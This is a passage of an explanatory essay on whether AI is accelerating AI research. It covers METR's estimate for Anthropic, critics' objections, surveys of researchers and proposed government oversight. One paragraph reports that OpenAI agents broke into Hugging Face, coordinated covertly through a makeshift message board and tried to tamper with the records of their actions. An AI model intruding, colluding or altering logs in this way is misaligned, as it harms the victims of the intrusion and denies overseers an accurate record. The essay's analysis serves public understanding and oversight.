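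The data behind the estimates have problems too. Researchers measured how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently companies can run them. They also measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which is an imperfect measure. Computing power grew rapidly during the same years, and some improvements work well only on very large computers. Some gains attributed to researchers might therefore have come partly from hardware, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

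### Computing power, people and time

A fixed stock of computers might stop an intelligence explosion even if r is above 1. The limited data suggest that this would happen if researchers need proportionally larger experiments as the leading models grow. In 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms would ease this constraint by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. The 2026 paper, which they co-signed, is more cautious. If efficiency doubles, each experiment needs half as much computing power, but companies can also train a model that is effectively twice as large. Researchers may then need larger experiments to find out what works for that model, which would leave the constraint in place. Experiments may not have to grow this way, since researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, but the paper says more data is needed to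 settle the question.

Training data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. Training on problems with checkable answers eases this limit in mathematics and programming. It should also suit much of AI research, because an AI system can change code, run it and measure the result. Fewer problems in biology have answers that can be checked so quickly.

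The evidence about hard-to-automate tasks is mostly theoretical. Davidson and others found in July 2026 that rapid automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth despite such tasks. But nobody has measured which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow everything else. Davidson and others also have no direct evidence about slow processes. The most important is training a new model, which can take three months or more. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, or find ways to train it faster, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

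Chan and colleagues concluded that the existing evidence was consistent with an intelligence explosion. They wrote that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start one, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

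These numbers don't establish how much faster Anthropic is making progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the company's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa assumed that the code was as good as before, and all the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. The effect is smaller if programmers now accept longer or less useful code because it takes less effort to produce.

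METR investigated more directly between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

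Its main evidence was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

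METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This answers an objection from earlier in the year, when *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that a jump in the scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview might be temporary because the model was probably larger than its predecessors.

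The greatest weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that outsiders can't check much of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust its judgement about the redacted evidence.

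METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) rejected an argument that relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

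### Why a doubling takes so much labour

Doubling progress requires far more than doubling research labour, as Ajeya Cotra explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers is fixed, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it requires four times as much labour and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra raised the estimate to very roughly ten times as much labour to account for the easy discoveries that faster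 research uses up.

Anthropic employees informally report a similar figure, about twelve, although METR has found such reports unreliable. Cotra took the estimate as a sign that superintelligence might be much closer than most outside researchers had thought. But under her own assumptions, the estimate also implies strong bottlenecks. If AI already multiplies researchers' labour by ten and this only doubles progress, another large increase in labour would bring a much smaller increase in speed.

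Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The company wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. METR's public data are inconclusive, with a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate and a wide margin of error.

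### OpenAI and Google

Chan and colleagues also quote more general statements from OpenAI and Google, which METR published in May 2026. OpenAI reported that nearly every part of the company used AI, and that agents helped train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google reported that its staff used AI in almost all programming, technical design and work on research ideas, though to varying degrees. These statements show how widely the companies use AI, but not how much faster it makes them.

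The models also have clear weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic, so its estimate may not apply to other companies.

### Naam and Salvaggio

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who has been a fellow of Hughes's technoprogressive institute, questioned the idea of an intelligence explosion in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and argued that one was not imminent. The essay appeared on the economist Noah Smith's blog on 27 September, the day before Chan and colleagues released their paper. Naam had also tried to rescale Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview, because a company may tune its models to its own tests and so get higher scores than an independent evaluator would.

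This concern about scores still applies after METR's report. The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR thought the gap might mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models were less tuned to tests than theirs. Only the second would make Anthropic's progress look more impressive than the tests suggest.

An outsider in September also had good reason to question whether an explosion was under way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. He thought unreleased models ruled this out, but companies can't expect sceptics to be persuaded by models they aren't allowed to see.

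In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) criticised the company evidence itself, pointing out that METR's report relied on redacted material and came out less than two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A reputation for accelerating progress could be worth a great deal of money then. Salvaggio called the report "commissioned by Anthropic", which is misleading unless readers also know that METR took no payment. However, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked the industry in September to slow down, so evidence that his own company was speeding up was also embarrassing.

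Salvaggio's technical argument was that tests favour questions with checkable answers, and companies now train models to produce such answers. He accepted that the resulting gains in programming are real, but doubted that they extend to everything else a self-improving system would need, especially the ability to choose good questions and abandon bad ones. He also thought many copies of one model would tend to converge on the same ideas.

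An experiment from the summer of 2026 supports him. Researchers asked AI agents to investigate questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did not see the papers, and the human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they kept following approaches that had clearly failed and made poor use of feedback.

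This result is compatible with METR's estimate because the two concern different situations. At Anthropic, people still choose most of the questions and AI helps them find answers faster, whereas the experiment tested whether agents could manage without people. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up research, but more reason to doubt that companies can soon remove humans from the process. The main uncertainty is how long the agents' weakness will last. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, though predicting whether someone else's idea will work is easier than running a whole investigation.

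Patel made a similar distinction in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he answered critics of his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. One reader used AI at work every day and had seen nothing like the improvement Patel described. Patel agreed that present models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. An office worker's experience is therefore a poor guide to progress inside an AI company, as programming scores are to the rest of the economy.

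Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, came to doubt that the safety debate should concentrate on this question. One incident in the paper supports that doubt because it happened without an intelligence explosion. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. An explosion would leave people less time to deal with such behaviour, but they have to deal with it in any case.

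### What the paper asks of governments

Companies use their best AI systems internally before releasing them, so research could become largely automated without outsiders knowing. Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside the companies. They suggest compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and how spending is divided between staff, experiments and AI labour. These figures would also improve estimates of r. Governments might require independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, or station inspectors at companies, as the United States does at nuclear power stations.

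They also ask governments to prepare ways to slow automated research, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, procedures for pausing particular work in data centres, and methods for checking that companies and countries keep their agreements. Such checks would help to answer Vinge's argument from competition. The paper does not call for the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wants.

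The paper acknowledges that these powers could do harm if, for example, a government used them to slow every company except one it favoured. It also warns that an intelligence explosion could let a small group inside a company or a government overpower the institutions meant to restrain it. It suggests giving courts, legislatures and ordinary citizens access to AI systems that could help them detect abuses. Technoprogressives have long worried about who controls powerful technology, and here several leading AI scientists give this problem as much attention as the loss of control to machines.

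The requests for information are the easiest to defend, because they would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. If Naam is right, standard measurements would help show it. The case for strict limits on progress depends more on evidence that the authors call preliminary.

### How typical are the authors?

The warning's signatories are not a random sample of AI researchers. Only two of the 25 members of the 2009 panel signed it, and many of the other signatories work at AI companies or at institutes that study AI risks. The company scientists have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they may also overestimate the importance of their own work.

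Surveys suggest that this view of the mechanism is fairly common. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority of those who answered gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

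The authors are probably less typical in thinking that this might happen soon. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. A researcher could hold that view and still accept that full automation, if it ever came, would be explosive. Both surveys are older than the systems Chan and colleagues describe, so they cannot establish what most researchers think now.

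### Did the arguments or the evidence change minds?

The 2009 panel's terms of reference included Good's and Vinge's ideas, and the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but most of its members evidently remained unpersuaded. When Selman later explained why researchers had begun to take the subject seriously, he listed working perception, deep learning and commercial investment, and named no book or essay. The 2026 paper likewise bases its case mainly on what AI systems have recently done. For these researchers, new evidence seems to have mattered more than singularitarian writing.

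The same thing happened on a smaller scale after METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026. They had known the arguments for years, so only the measurement was new to them.

The older writing still determined much of what researchers looked for. The paper by Chan and colleagues begins with the idea of AI systems that design better successors, cites Good for it, and draws on recent work by Ord and the team behind AI 2027. Researchers would not have inferred a feedback loop from figures on code and test scores alone, so someone had to propose it before they could estimate r.

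Neither document explains why Horvitz or McIlraith signed the 2026 paper. They may have changed their minds, or they may have been less sceptical in 2009 than the panel as a whole. The two positions are also compatible, since a person could reasonably have thought an intelligence explosion unlikely in 2009 and possible in 2026. In 2009 some panellists had asked for a proper definition of an intelligence explosion and for technical work on its likelihood. The 2026 paper supplies the definition, but estimates of the likelihood still depend largely on data that only the companies hold.
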